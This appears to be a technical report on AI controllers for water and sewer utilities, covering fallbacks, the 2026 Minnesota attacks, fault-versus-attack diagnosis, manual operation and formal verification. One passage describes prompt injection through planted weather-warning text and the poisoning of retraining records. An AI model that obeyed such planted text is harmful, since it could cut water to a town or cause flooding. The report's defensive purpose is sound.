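An intruder could cause considerable damage, possibly a flood, just by triggering a sewer's handover to the level rules before a storm. In Tian and colleagues' simulations, far more water escaped under those rules than under the language-model agents. A false pollution alarm could make a waterworks close its inlet and leave the town on stored water. If staff need three hours to test the water by hand and demand is 60 cubic metres an hour, the AI controller should keep the stored water level above 1.9 m.

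It is better to reduce the performance lost when the fallback takes over than to make the supervisor slower to hand over, because a delay would help an intruder who wants to get a dangerous command through. This is another reason to let a doubtful gauge move only one site down one step. In a sewer, PLCs that can start pumping early on an official storm warning would probably keep part of the AI controller's advantage after a handover. The stations also have to be able to run on the fallback for as long as recovery takes, because if control returns only after a person has found the cause, an intruder can keep the AI controller out by repeating the disturbance.

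### What an AI controller adds

No water utility appears to have reported an attack aimed at the learned part of a controller. The risks below are therefore inferences from how such controllers work.

If an intruder falsifies a few months of records and the vendor retrains the model on them, the model will treat the false pattern as normal. Restoring the PLC would not undo this, because the error is in the model. The utility would need the earlier version of the model and a set of older, trusted records to test each new version against.

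An intruder can also alter the inputs to a model that works correctly, such as the demand forecast. If the forecast for the morning is too low, the AI controller may let the tank fall to 1.4 m just before the peak. This breaks no limit, but it leaves the town with 40 minutes of water above the minimum instead of several hours, and a follow-up attack on the pump would do much more harm. A minimum reserve that does not depend on the forecast would prevent this.

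Unlike older controllers, language-model agents may mistake text they are meant to read for instructions. Tian and colleagues' agents read weather warnings, so a sentence planted in a warning might cause them to keep the pumps off. The final check in their design would probably reject an action that broke the written operating rules, but a harmful action can comply with those rules. The text that agents read should therefore never be able to change the limits, the supervisor or the fallback. AI can also reduce the skill and time that attackers need.

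The FBI and EPA warn that when a contractor sets up similar networks for several customers, an intruder who breaks into one may be able to break into others the same way. CISA found that the targeted connections included cellular modems that owners may have no record of. A vendor that runs AI controllers for many towns through the same kind of remote link could expose those towns to the same risk.

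### Telling an attack from a fault

Operators need to know what caused an alarm because a burst pipe needs a repair crew, a bad gauge needs replacing, and an attack requires someone to isolate the site and check the others. In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can tell these causes apart. They simulated C-Town, a standard test network with seven tanks and 11 pumps, and produced six-hour records of four kinds of event: concealed attacks, physical faults, harmless changes in operation and sensor faults. A program called Jev, which needs no training on such events, then chose the most likely cause from a summary of evidence that included water balances and comparisons with a hydraulic model.

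The main measure was macro-F1, which combines the share of true cases a method finds with how often its verdicts are right, averaged over the four causes. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.25. On familiar kinds of event, Jev scored 0.62 to 0.64 and a set of hand-written rules scored 0.56 to 0.61, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The better of two large language models on familiar events scored 0.72, against 0.63 for Jev on the same records, but it took about 40 seconds per decision while Jev took about one.

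A conventional classifier trained on 200 labelled examples did much better, scoring 0.89 to 0.93. But when Mu and colleagues removed one type of event from its training data and tested it on that type, its score fell to between 0.23 and 0.26. This is a serious weakness for a utility, which may never have recorded a confirmed attack and is unlikely to have examples of the next one. The lack of examples affected Jev less, but on wholly new families of events it averaged only 0.51, below the fully trained classifier's 0.69.

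Jev recognised only 34 per cent of concealed attacks, compared with 60 to 71 per cent of the other causes. A quarter of the events in the benchmark were attacks, whereas nearly all alarms in a real network have innocent causes. If 5 of a utility's 1,000 alarms in a year were attacks, and the software wrongly attributed 5 per cent of the others to attacks, it would identify about two of the attacks and report about 50 that had not happened.

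Mu and colleagues suggest using Jev to settle the harmless cases and passing the rest to a slower language model. To limit mistakes, the system accepts a harmless verdict only if the hand-written rules agree. This cut the slower model's caseload by 35 to 38 per cent without a measurable loss of overall accuracy. On unfamiliar events, however, 21 of the 76 records that this first screen passed as harmless were attacks. The slower model would have missed many of them anyway, but the screen still reduced the number of attacks rated serious enough to prompt a response from 20 to 15 out of 50.

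Wear and tampering can also look alike. Mu and colleagues added rules to catch concealed attacks, but the rules classed every case of pump wear as an attack. A town with neglected pumps would get many of these false alarms and might start to ignore them.

All the data came from simulations, and each record ended two to six hours after the event began. The example tank can overflow within four hours, so such a diagnosis could arrive too late to protect it. Mu and colleagues recommend keeping physical interlocks as the last line of defence.

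The first response should therefore be safe whatever the cause, with the floats holding the level and someone sent to read the local gauge. The diagnosis matters more afterwards, because a crew that repairs an apparent fault and reconnects the site may be letting an intruder back in. According to cyberwarrior76, a utility in Georgia treated its night-time failure as ordinary pump trouble for seven days before linking it to the July attacks. After any failure they can't explain, staff should compare the PLC's program with the offline copy.

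## Working around a failed controller, including by hand

The town keeps using water while staff find out whether a pump has broken down or somebody has tampered with it. The fallback controller may not help, because it often shares the PLC and the pump with the AI controller. Someone then has to keep the water flowing another way.

### What counts as a workaround

A workaround uses other equipment or people to keep the essential function going without the failed part. It usually begins when a person decides to use it, and it can replace the pump as well as the software. A fallback controller, by contrast, takes over automatically and normally drives the same pump. Utilities often need a workaround first, to gain time to repair the failed part and put it back into service.

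An unsafe bypass also keeps the water flowing, but it removes a protection. Suppose the float switch at 4.9 m in the example tank trips falsely and stops the pump. An electrician can bridge the float with a wire and restart the pump. This is a workaround if somebody watches the level from beside the tank until a new float arrives, because that person replaces the float. If the crew leaves the wire in place and nobody watches the tank, it has lost its last protection against an overflow. A float that staff test every year has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.005. Leaving the wire in place for one week adds 7 ÷ 365, or 0.019, which makes the year's average almost five times as high. Operators also remove a protection when they silence an alarm during a fault and forget to switch it back on.

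### The main kinds

Suppose the PLC at the example tank fails with the pump off and the level at 3 m. The tank holds 400 cubic metres above its minimum and the town draws 60 an hour.

| Workaround | Example | Time until the tank reaches its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Stored water | The town lives off the tank | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Lower service | Residents cut their use to 40 cubic metres an hour | 10 hours |
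| Another source | A neighbouring town's pipe brings 50 an hour | 40 hours |
| Lower service and another source | Both of these | No limit |
| Spare pump | A portable diesel pump delivers 80 an hour | No limit while the fuel lasts |
| Manual operation | Someone switches the town's own pump by hand | No limit while the staff last |

Lower service can also mean reduced pressure or a boil-water notice. Reducing pressure saves water but may leave upper floors and hydrants short. A boil-water notice lets the utility keep supplying water for toilets, washing and firefighting when it can't confirm that the water is properly disinfected. Boiling kills germs but doesn't remove excess chemicals, so a notice doesn't protect people from a doser that adds too much. In a storm sewer, lower service hardly helps because most of the inflow is rain.

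A workaround can be unavailable when a controller fails. Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Perfect storm’ led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* describes a computer problem in Golden Valley that stopped neighbouring cities' water systems from communicating. Two water towers closed as a precaution. The usual backup, a third tower, was out of service for planned maintenance, and people in three suburbs had to boil their water or buy it. Richmond's half-empty reservoir in January 2025 was a similar case. Before planned maintenance, a utility should check which workarounds will be unavailable, and keep more water in the remaining tanks until the work is finished.

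### Braham

On the morning of 27 July 2026, during the wave of attacks on American water systems, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, noticed that the water tower needed filling but the well was not running. The mayor told MPR News that the plant had power but no working controls (*Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems*, 2026). The city asked its roughly 1,700 residents to use less water. According to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. The tower usually holds enough water for two days, and nobody lost their supply.

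Other accounts differ on how staff did it. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026) credits workers who took manual control of the pump, while *Cyberattacks highlight risks to Minnesota drinking water systems* (Carlson, 2026) reports that officials shut down the whole computer system and that the water was back by Monday night. Staff may well have done all of this, running the pump by hand while they restored the controls. The difference matters to anyone copying Braham because a backup helps only if the PLC still works and the copy is clean, while manual control requires a switch and someone who knows how to use it.

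Most of Braham's safety margin came from stored water. That margin seems to have been wider than the narrow one that SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* (2026) describes for Minnesota, since 90 minutes is about 3 per cent of two days. However, the tower was already due for a refill and so held less than usual. It also helped that staff could change the chemical doses only inside the plant, as the city administrator told Carlson, so an intruder could not have altered them from outside.

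A town that has time can also restore its controls more carefully. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to check a backup for malicious instructions before loading it, which is hard to do properly while the town is running out of water.

Braham's automation was conventional, and an AI controller could have left less time to recover. If the pump at the example tank stops just after the AI controller has let the level fall to 1.4 m, the water will reach the minimum level in 80 minutes. A recovery as fast as Braham's would come ten minutes after that.

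### Plymouth

At about half past midnight on the same day, 14 sewage lift stations went offline in Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 people. A lift station pumps sewage up from a low point so it can flow on by gravity. Two water towers also stopped sending readings. Staff disconnected the equipment from outside networks and switched to what the public works director, Michael Thompson, called "a full manual operation" in CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026). The links were working again on Tuesday afternoon, and water levels and quality were unaffected, according to City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026).

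"Manual" probably meant inspecting the stations more than running their pumps by hand. The city described a communications outage, and Thompson told MPR News that crews went out to check that the stations and towers were working properly. He also warned that sewage could have reached basements if the stations had not been pumping, which suggests that most of them were. If so, Plymouth recovered because its pumps could run without the link, crews noticed the fault in the middle of the night, and the city had a plan for such events and extra staff to carry it out. A week later, crews were still making manual checks although the systems were back.

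South St. Paul also ran the affected functions by hand, according to Carlson. In Maple Plain, the mayor declared a local emergency, but staff kept water and sewage services running normally, according to City of Maple Plain's *Press Release Cyber Security Incident*. In a separate incident, longform.social reports 16 hours of manual operation at the treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota. These episodes lasted hours or a few days, so they are weak evidence about how long a small staff could keep going.

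### How many people it takes

The number of crews on duty depends on how many sites they have to visit and how often:

crews = sites × time per visit ÷ time between visits

Suppose a utility has 16 sites and each visit takes half an hour, including the drive. One round takes 8 crew-hours. If each site needs a visit every 2 hours, the utility needs four crews on duty. Keeping that up day and night for a week takes 672 crew-hours, or about 17 crews working 40 hours each.

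The equipment that still works at the sites largely determines the time between visits. For 16 sewage stations like the one in the earlier example, whose well fills in half an hour at ordinary inflow:

| What still works | Time between visits | Crews on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Floats run the pumps reliably | 24 hours | One, for a single 8-hour shift |
| Floats run the pumps, but staff suspect tampering | 2 hours | Four |
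| Pumps run only when someone switches them | 30 minutes | 16, one for each station |

With a pair of working float switches at each station, the utility can therefore need 15 fewer crews in an emergency. If a storm fills the well in five minutes, even 16 crews would have to stay at the stations without a break.

Automation that reduces staff gradually removes the manual option. Suppose remote monitoring and an AI controller let the utility cut the crews making daily rounds from four to two. On ordinary days service is no worse and the wage bill falls. But after a failure, two crews can visit all 16 sites only every 4 hours, or eight of them every 2 hours. The loss resembles a hidden failure because nobody notices it until the town needs the missing crews. SecureWorld lists fewer site visits among the reasons utilities connected their equipment to the internet.

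Braham's two public works employees have run the treatment plant by hand, on site, since the attack, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). The mayor says another employee would strain the budget. Two people working 40 hours a week can cover 80 of the week's 168 hours, so the arrangement works only if the plant can safely be left unattended more than half the time.

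Borrowing staff from neighbouring towns is cheaper than hiring, but less dependable when the same attack or flood affects those towns too. More than 30 Minnesota systems were hit within two days. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in guidance written with international partners, warns that operators in a crisis will compete for vendors, fuel, chemicals and specialists. Some operators avoid this dependence by doing without remote technology. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had kept it out of his sewage system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise.

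A utility that wants an AI controller should calculate how many crews it needs before it cuts any jobs. If it can't afford them, it needs larger tanks or better local controls, so that each site can go longer without a visit.

### People or computers as the last resort

As of 2026, the FBI and EPA advise utilities to maintain and practise manual operation, which they call vital immediately after an incident. ASIS International reports that Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wants Congress to pay for manual controls and regularly practised plans.

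The designers of the Maeslant storm-surge barrier gave the decision to close it to a computer because they considered people too likely to fail. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) puts the chance that a person fails at a complex task, such as deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it, at one in a thousand. The control software was allowed to fail to close the barrier less than once in 10,000 times. The limit for failing to reopen it was once in 100,000, because river water building up on the landward side could destroy the barrier. On these figures, a human controller would exceed the first limit tenfold and the second a hundredfold.

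Chaudron and colleagues offer no data for the one-in-a-thousand figure, and the limits for the software were requirements that its makers then had to show it met. The computer also follows fixed rules. The argument therefore supports simple, carefully checked automation, but doesn't apply to an AI controller whose failure rate nobody knows.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because it matters whether the person has to approve the computer's decision or steps in only after the computer has failed. If a person must approve every closure, either of them can prevent it, and the chance of failure is about

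0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011

or 11 times the computer's own. If the person acts only when the computer has failed, both have to fail:

0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

If the computer fails one time in 10,000 and the person backing it up fails one time in 1,000, both will fail together one time in 10 million, provided the failures are independent, which they seldom are. Someone who takes over at night with half the screens blank might fail one time in ten. Both would then fail one time in 100,000, which is still ten times better than the computer alone. But a person who can take over when the computer fails can also take over when it is right, so the plan has to state when taking over is allowed.

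Whether a person is any use as the last resort depends on the time available, the complexity of the task and the quality of the information:

| Case | Time | Task | Information | Better last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richmond's flooded basement | Under 3 minutes | Close the filters' outlet valves | Lost with the batteries | Valves that close by themselves |
| Maeslant barrier | Hours | Predict the water level, then float, move and sink two huge gates | Forecasts and measurements | A computer, with people behind it |
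| Braham's well | A day or more | Restart one pump | Staff on site | People |
| Example tank with a false reading | 75 minutes or more | Stop one pump | A painted scale at the tank | A float switch, then people |

When operators have only three minutes to act, their skill makes no difference because they can't reach the site in time. When they have hours and the sequence is complicated, a well-tested program probably makes fewer mistakes than a person. The program loses that advantage when the readings are false, because it acts on the wrong number every time, while a person can walk to the tank and look.

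CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. It also advises utilities to keep a way back to traditional automation or manual operation. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, which is a reason to have the float switch respond first and the operator second.

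### Loss of skill

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the weakness of relying on people. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to the operators. Operators who take over need the manual skill to steady the process and the understanding to diagnose the fault, but the manual skill deteriorates when they don't use it.

Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Suppose, for example, that a chlorine dose has slipped from 1 to 0.8 milligrams a litre, and the water takes 30 minutes to reach the sensor. An operator out of practice adds 0.2, sees no change after ten minutes and adds another 0.2, then does the same at twenty minutes. The dose is now 1.4, and the first correction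 is still ten minutes from the sensor. A practised operator would add 0.2 once and wait the full 30 minutes for the sensor to show the result.

The problem has persisted since 1983, although the equipment has changed. *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a review of Bainbridge's paper, still proposes research on the issues she raised. CISA lists the loss of manual skills among the risks of AI in industrial control but does not say how fast they fade, and for waterworks the rate may be unknown. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. A utility should include that time in its decision time when it compares its response with the time to harm.

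The more reliable an AI controller is, the less practice operators get at running the plant by hand. If it fails twice a year and five operators share the shifts, each of them takes over about once every two and a half years, quite possibly in a storm. The remedy is to run the plant by hand on a scheduled day each month. This gives up about 3 per cent of whatever the AI controller saves, which is a small loss provided the staff do it in calm weather and leave the floats connected.

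### What the operator needs

An operator who takes over needs information and controls that don't pass through the AI controller. For the example tank, the minimum is a painted scale, a hand switch at the pump, a chlorine test kit, a torch, the keys and a telephone or radio that works without the utility's network. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. A person can hear a pump running dry, or feel vibration in a motor that the screen shows as stopped.

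The operator also needs settings on paper. An AI controller may adjust the dose every few minutes in ways that nobody can reproduce by hand, so a simple table has to replace it. For example, the table might set 160 grams of chlorine an hour at a flow of 160 cubic metres an hour, 80 grams at 80 cubic metres, and none when the water stops. These settings only have to be safe, so it is acceptable that they will be less economical than the AI controller's.

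Electricians should check whether the "hand" position of the pump switch bypasses the interlocks as well as the PLC, as it does on some panels. On such a panel, a tired operator who starts the pump and drives to the next site may leave it running without interlocks and not know it. The float at 4.9 m should cut the power in every position of the switch.

### Writing and rehearsing the plan

The instructions for one site should fit on a card inside the door of the control cabinet. For the example tank, it might read:

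| Point | Instruction |
|---|---|
| When to begin | The pump has ignored commands, or nobody has been able to confirm the level, for 10 minutes |
| First | Read the painted scale, then turn the pump switch to "hand" |
| Running | Start the pump at 2 m and stop it at 4 m |
| Next visit | Within 2½ hours of starting the pump and 3 hours of stopping it |
| If the pump won't start | Open the neighbouring town's pipe and ask residents to save water |
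| Never | Bridge a float or leave an alarm switched off |
| When to end | Someone has found the cause and checked the PLC's program. The PLC then runs the pump for a day before the AI controller returns |

The visiting times are based on the worst cases. The level rises from 2 to 4 m in two and a half hours if the pump is on and nobody is drawing water. It falls back to 2 m in three hours and twenty minutes if the pump is off and demand is at its peak of 120 cubic metres an hour.

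The utility also needs a plan that covers all its sites together. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends identifying the most important customers, such as other essential services, and setting a target for how much they must receive. It also recommends deciding in advance what triggers each step of disconnection and keeping a paper copy of the plan. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* notes that many utilities can't fully isolate every site, so their plans have to list the links that stay open and who watches them.

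The planned duration matters as much as the first hour. CISA advises preparing for isolated operation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Keeping four crews on duty around the clock for eight weeks would take nearly 5,400 crew-hours, which few utilities could staff. A plan for that long has to restore the local controls within days so that the crews can go back to one visit a day.

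A rehearsal should cover all the vital sites at once, because testing one at a time can miss hidden dependencies they share. The Australian Signals Directorate's examples include login services and clocks on the office network that the control system relies on. Sites can also share staff. One crew may easily manage one station in half an hour, but 16 stations on the same night need more crews than are available.

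Staff should time each step in a drill and compare the total with the time available before harm occurs. At Richmond, a timed drill would have shown that closing the filters' inlet gates by hand took at least 30 minutes, while the basement would start to flood in less than three. Some drills should take place at night, with the screens off and whoever is on duty. The plan should use the slowest time, since the best operator may be away when the controller fails.

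## Testing whether the fallback works

A timed drill shows whether staff can take over, but a utility cannot create a flood to test its fallback, so it has to combine several methods. A mathematical proof can cover every possible sensor reading, but only in a simplified model of the plant. A live drill uses the real pump and tank, but tests them on a single night, in that night's weather.

### Proving a simple interlock

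A model checker is software that searches every state a control program can reach for one that breaks a given rule. Simple interlocks are easy to check this way. In *ESBMC-GraphPLC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) checked three PLC programs written as ladder diagrams, a notation that resembles relay wiring. A typical rule is that a pump runs only while the low-level switch is on. Their tool lets each sensor take any value in each cycle of the program. It shows that the rule holds in the first cycles, and that if it holds in the preceding cycles it also holds in the next one, so the rule holds however long the program runs. Each proof took less than 70 milliseconds.

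The tool's predecessor had also reported such diagrams as safe, but it could not translate them and was checking an empty program in which the pump never ran, so no rule about the pump could fail. A sensible precaution is to put a deliberate error into the program and see whether the tool finds it. The new tool still can't handle decimal numbers, so it could check a rule about a float switch but not one about a level of 4.7 m. It also represents timers only roughly.

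### The Maeslant barrier's software

Engineers have applied such methods to the Maeslant storm-surge barrier since the 1990s. The barrier uses two programs, neither of which is an AI controller. BOS decides when to close the barrier. BesW carries out most of the steps, which include flooding the docks where the two gates rest, opening the dock doors, and moving water in and out of the gates to sink and refloat them.

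According to *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, by Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, BOS had to meet SIL 4, the strictest grade, with a chance below 1 in 100,000 of failing to close or reopen the barrier when it should. (Chaudron and colleagues give a looser limit for closing, 1 in 10,000.) The designers described its functions and data in Z, a notation based on set theory, and the order of events in Promela, a language that a model checker can read. They ran the model checker on three critical parts, which supervise the other subsystems, collect measurements and command the barrier's PLC. They checked much of the Z description by hand, and programmers then wrote the code by hand. Nobody formally described the script with the rules for when and how to close the barrier.

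Each step done by hand can introduce an error that the proof doesn't cover. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) mentions a later study that compared the code of one BOS component with its Z description and found discrepancies.

Goorden and colleagues revisited the decision script, partly because few companies still know Z. They modelled part of it as 19 components and 95 requirements, and within seconds a program generated a controller that satisfies all the requirements. Finding the right requirements was harder. At first they required the docks to fill only after the harbour control centre had confirmed a message. The barrier's experts said that BOS should wait a limited time for the confirmation, then issue a warning and carry on. Under the original requirement, a broken link to the harbour could have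 kept the barrier open in a storm, even though the controller provably met its requirements.

Beers and colleagues specified the whole of BesW, including its manual and test modes and its behaviour when equipment fails. They condensed a design document with 15,000 lines of low-level PLC code into about 5,000 lines of the modelling language mCRL2. The model has about 500 trillion possible states. They checked 40 properties, each in less than 40 minutes, on a computer with 1.5 terabytes of memory. One property forbids the software to trim a gate while the gate is moving out of its dock. Another requires the software to treat a dock door as fully open exactly when at least two switches indicate that it is open. The method can also express requirements that something must eventually happen, which are important because a barrier that never moved would satisfy every rule that only forbids actions.

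Of the 40 properties, 36 held as first written and three held after rewording. The barrier's experts had deliberately made one of those three false, and the check caught it. The remaining property, that the dock pumps stay off while a gate is badly positioned, came from an outdated document. The modelling also exposed a design error that can let more pumps run than the power budget allows when pumps fail. Ordinary tests could easily miss such an error because it appears only after something else has broken.

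These results apply to the design, but the code that will replace the present software could differ from it. Beers and colleagues also allowed only selected water levels, left out some combinations of pump and valve failures, and simplified the timing. They assumed that BOS would send its commands in a sensible order, but a fault or an intruder could change that order.

In *STORM_SAFE Formal Methods*, Volk, Goorden and colleagues checked 53 requirements for the Princess Marijke locks in the Netherlands, which include a flood barrier. They found that a rule for the emergency stop was missing, and that a failed traffic light or water-level sensor could prevent the barrier from closing. No controller can guarantee closure if any part may fail, so they suggest requiring instead that the barrier close with a probability of 0.9999.

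### Why a neural network is harder to prove

A PLC program has few enough rules that engineers can see which applies in each situation. In a common type of neural network, each unit is either active or inactive, so 100 units allow up to 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Most never occur, but a verifier has to rule them out.

Checking the network alone is not enough either, because whether it is safe to run the pump at 4 m depends on the demand and on what the network will command half an hour later. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a proof about the whole loop has to cover every permitted starting state, every permitted disturbance and every step up to a fixed time horizon.

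The horizon has to be finite because the verifier tracks a range of possible states and its approximation errors accumulate with each step, according to *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automatic drug dosing. Suppose the level in the example tank starts between 2.9 and 3.1 m, and each half-hour step widens the calculated range by 5 cm at both ends. After 19 hours the range runs from 1 to 5 m. The verifier can then no longer rule out that the tank is empty or overflowing, even if the real level has hardly changed.

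One way round this is to prove that any controller is safe indefinitely if it stays within certain limits, called a control envelope, and then check only that the network stays within them. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proved that a car in a single motorway lane avoids collisions however long the trip. The work also exposed inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulator used to train the neural network.

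*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* reports the most relevant recent result for tanks, a test of a learned safety filter on a simulated four-tank system. One crude controller broke the limits in 94 per cent of time steps without the filter and in none with it. The paper also gives a condition under which such a filter would be safe indefinitely, but the condition assumes linear, exactly known equations, and the paper doesn't report that the tank filter met it. A conventional filter and an ordinary neural network also kept the tanks within their limits in every test, so the experiment doesn't show that the learned filter is safer than either of them for this process.

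### Proving the supervisor instead

The Simplex architecture requires a proof only for the simpler parts around the AI controller, not for the controller itself. For the upper limit of the example tank, the calculation behind the 4.7 m threshold is already such a proof. If sensor error is at most 0.1 m, and detection and stopping the pump together take at most 15 minutes, the level never exceeds 5 m, whatever the AI controller commands.

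Software can also derive the supervisor from the rules. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a program took less than a second to generate a supervisor for a simulated tank that must never overflow or run dry, and whose inflow switch must keep each position for at least three time steps. The learning controllers reached their best policy sooner with the supervisor than without it. Similarly, in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021), the software first works out which actions are safe even if chance events turn out as badly as possible, and only then learns the best of them. Attempts to prove properties of fallbacks go back at least to 1999, the date of work cited by Beers and colleagues on the rule that closes the Eastern Scheldt barrier in an emergency.

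The proof for the example tank relies on assumptions about the gauge, the pump and the tank that analysing the software cannot confirm. A gauge stuck at 3 m invalidates the proof. If the pump takes 20 minutes to stop instead of five, the level can reach 5.2 m. If the town fits a pump wheel that raises the flow by a fifth, much as AmerenUE did at Taum Sauk, the level can reach 5.04 m.

Assumptions about the surroundings can fail as well. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a pump that has to run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, which can explode. If the designers assume that the two never coincide, their filter has no permitted action when they do. The paper proposes software that detects the broken assumption and generates a new filter, which pumps only when there is no methane. Engineers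 have to check a fallback beforehand, so it seems safer to decide at the design stage what the pump does in this case than to let the software rewrite its own rules. The utility should also write down every assumption in the proof and test each one on the equipment it concerns.

### Simulation with injected faults

In fault injection, testers cause a failure on purpose and observe the response. With a simulator they can do this thousands of times without risk. Suppose the town lists ten faults for the example tank, such as a stuck gauge, a lost link and a pump that won't stop. That gives 10 single faults, 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. Testing each of these 175 cases with three starting water levels and four patterns of demand takes 2,100 runs, or 35 minutes at one second per run.

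Such runs are good for finding conflicting rules, but they can't show how quickly a real pump stops, because the programmer assumes the response time. The simulated network may also differ from any real one. Wen and colleagues, for example, converted some pipes in their standard network into pumps and valves so that their software had enough to control. This is reasonable for comparing control methods, but a utility needs a model of its own pipes, with response times that staff have measured on site.

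### Real controllers and laboratory water

The next step is to run the fallback on the real PLC, connected to a simulated tank. Testers can then see whether the program fits the hardware, how quickly it responds and what it does when a signal disappears. Volk and colleagues did this for the Maertenssas, a sluice in Flanders whose model contains 481 requirements. The PLC's processor and memory limited the test to eight gates, a limit that a simulation on an office computer would not have revealed. The team replayed historical data but still has to add and test several fault situations.

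Tests on a laboratory network use real water, pumps and sensors. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) describes a small water-treatment plant with linked tanks, where the researchers deliberately introduced errors and measured how well and how fast their monitor detected them. The PLC only passed data along, so the experiment did not test any fallback in the PLC.

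Earlier laboratory results show why this stage is worth doing. The level in Ledesma's tank at Aalborg crossed its limit because the supervisor's model was too simple, and one of Chew and colleagues' tanks filled up when the link was down for two hours. But a laboratory can't reproduce ten years of rust or kilometres of old pipe.

### From advice to control

In advice-only operation, the AI controller calculates commands for the real plant and an operator decides whether to enter them. The utility learns how often operators reject the advice and why, but little about the fallback, because operators stop the worst commands before they reach the equipment.

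One example of a staged introduction comes from outside the water sector, at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article produced with support from the supplier Yokogawa, describes a controller for a distillation column at ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible.

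The companies first built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. Engineers reviewed its actions and returned it for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Operators then spent six months checking its recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. After that, the controller commanded the valves itself, within fixed limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control.

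In January and February 2022, the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product. Over the following year, the plant used about 40 per cent less steam for this process than under manual control. The controller has now run for more than four years, and ENEOS says the model has caused no problems.

This is encouraging evidence for the AI controller but weak evidence for the fallback, because nobody needed to take over during those 35 days. A water utility should therefore also test handovers while the AI controller has only limited authority, for instance between 2.0 and 3.9 m in the example tank with staff on duty. It could force a handover once a week, at different water levels and times of day.

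### How many trials are enough

Suppose a fallback fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, the utility needs so many passes that a fallback with that failure probability would get through them all at most 5 times in 100:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

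| Failure probability to be shown | Failure-free trials | At one a week | At one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 7 months | 29 years |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 years | 299 years |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 58 years | 2,995 years |

If one trial fails, the last figure rises to about 4,700. The four-tank experiment used 100 runs for each setting, so a result with no failures shows only that fewer than about 3 per cent of such runs would fail. At ENEOS, the controller replaced some 3,400 manual adjustments over the 35 days, but these don't count as 3,400 trials, because adjustments made under similar conditions are not independent.

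The Maeslant barrier has one test closure a year, just before the storm season. At that rate, it would take about 3,000 years to show by testing alone that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. Even if every yearly test since the barrier opened in 1997 had succeeded, 29 closures would only show that it fails less than about one time in ten. Goorden and colleagues point out that testing the real barrier in extreme weather is practically impossible, so even this result would apply only to calm weather.

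Testing the parts separately is quicker. If the PLC at the example tank tested its float switch every night, it would take just over eight years to complete 3,000 trials. Ten identical tanks would together take ten months. But the results would apply only to the float switch, and mostly to ordinary nights.

### The chance that the Maeslant barrier fails to close

Engineers therefore calculate the barrier's reliability from the reliability of its parts. They use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failed closure back to the combinations of equipment faults, software faults and human errors that could cause it.

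*Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025) describes a barrier for which such calculations differed widely. The design requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 closures, but a 2003 analysis estimated about one in ten. The designers had estimated a single failure probability for all the software. The new analysis estimated one for each software task, and even the lowest was higher than the designers' total. The designers had also assumed a stricter safety organisation than Rijkswaterstaat had set up. The yearly tests could easily have missed the problem, because a barrier that fails one time in ten has a better than even chance of passing six tests in a row.

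Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not reach 1 in 1,000 and relaxed the requirement to 1 in 100, after a study found that the change would mean raising only 6 to 12 km of dykes. It also introduced formal procedures for repairing faults during a closure and began to plan maintenance according to risk. Managers have still struggled to meet the looser requirement. Failure to close accounts for more than 70 per cent of the calculated flood frequency in Rotterdam, so an error in the estimated probability of that failure has a large effect on the result.

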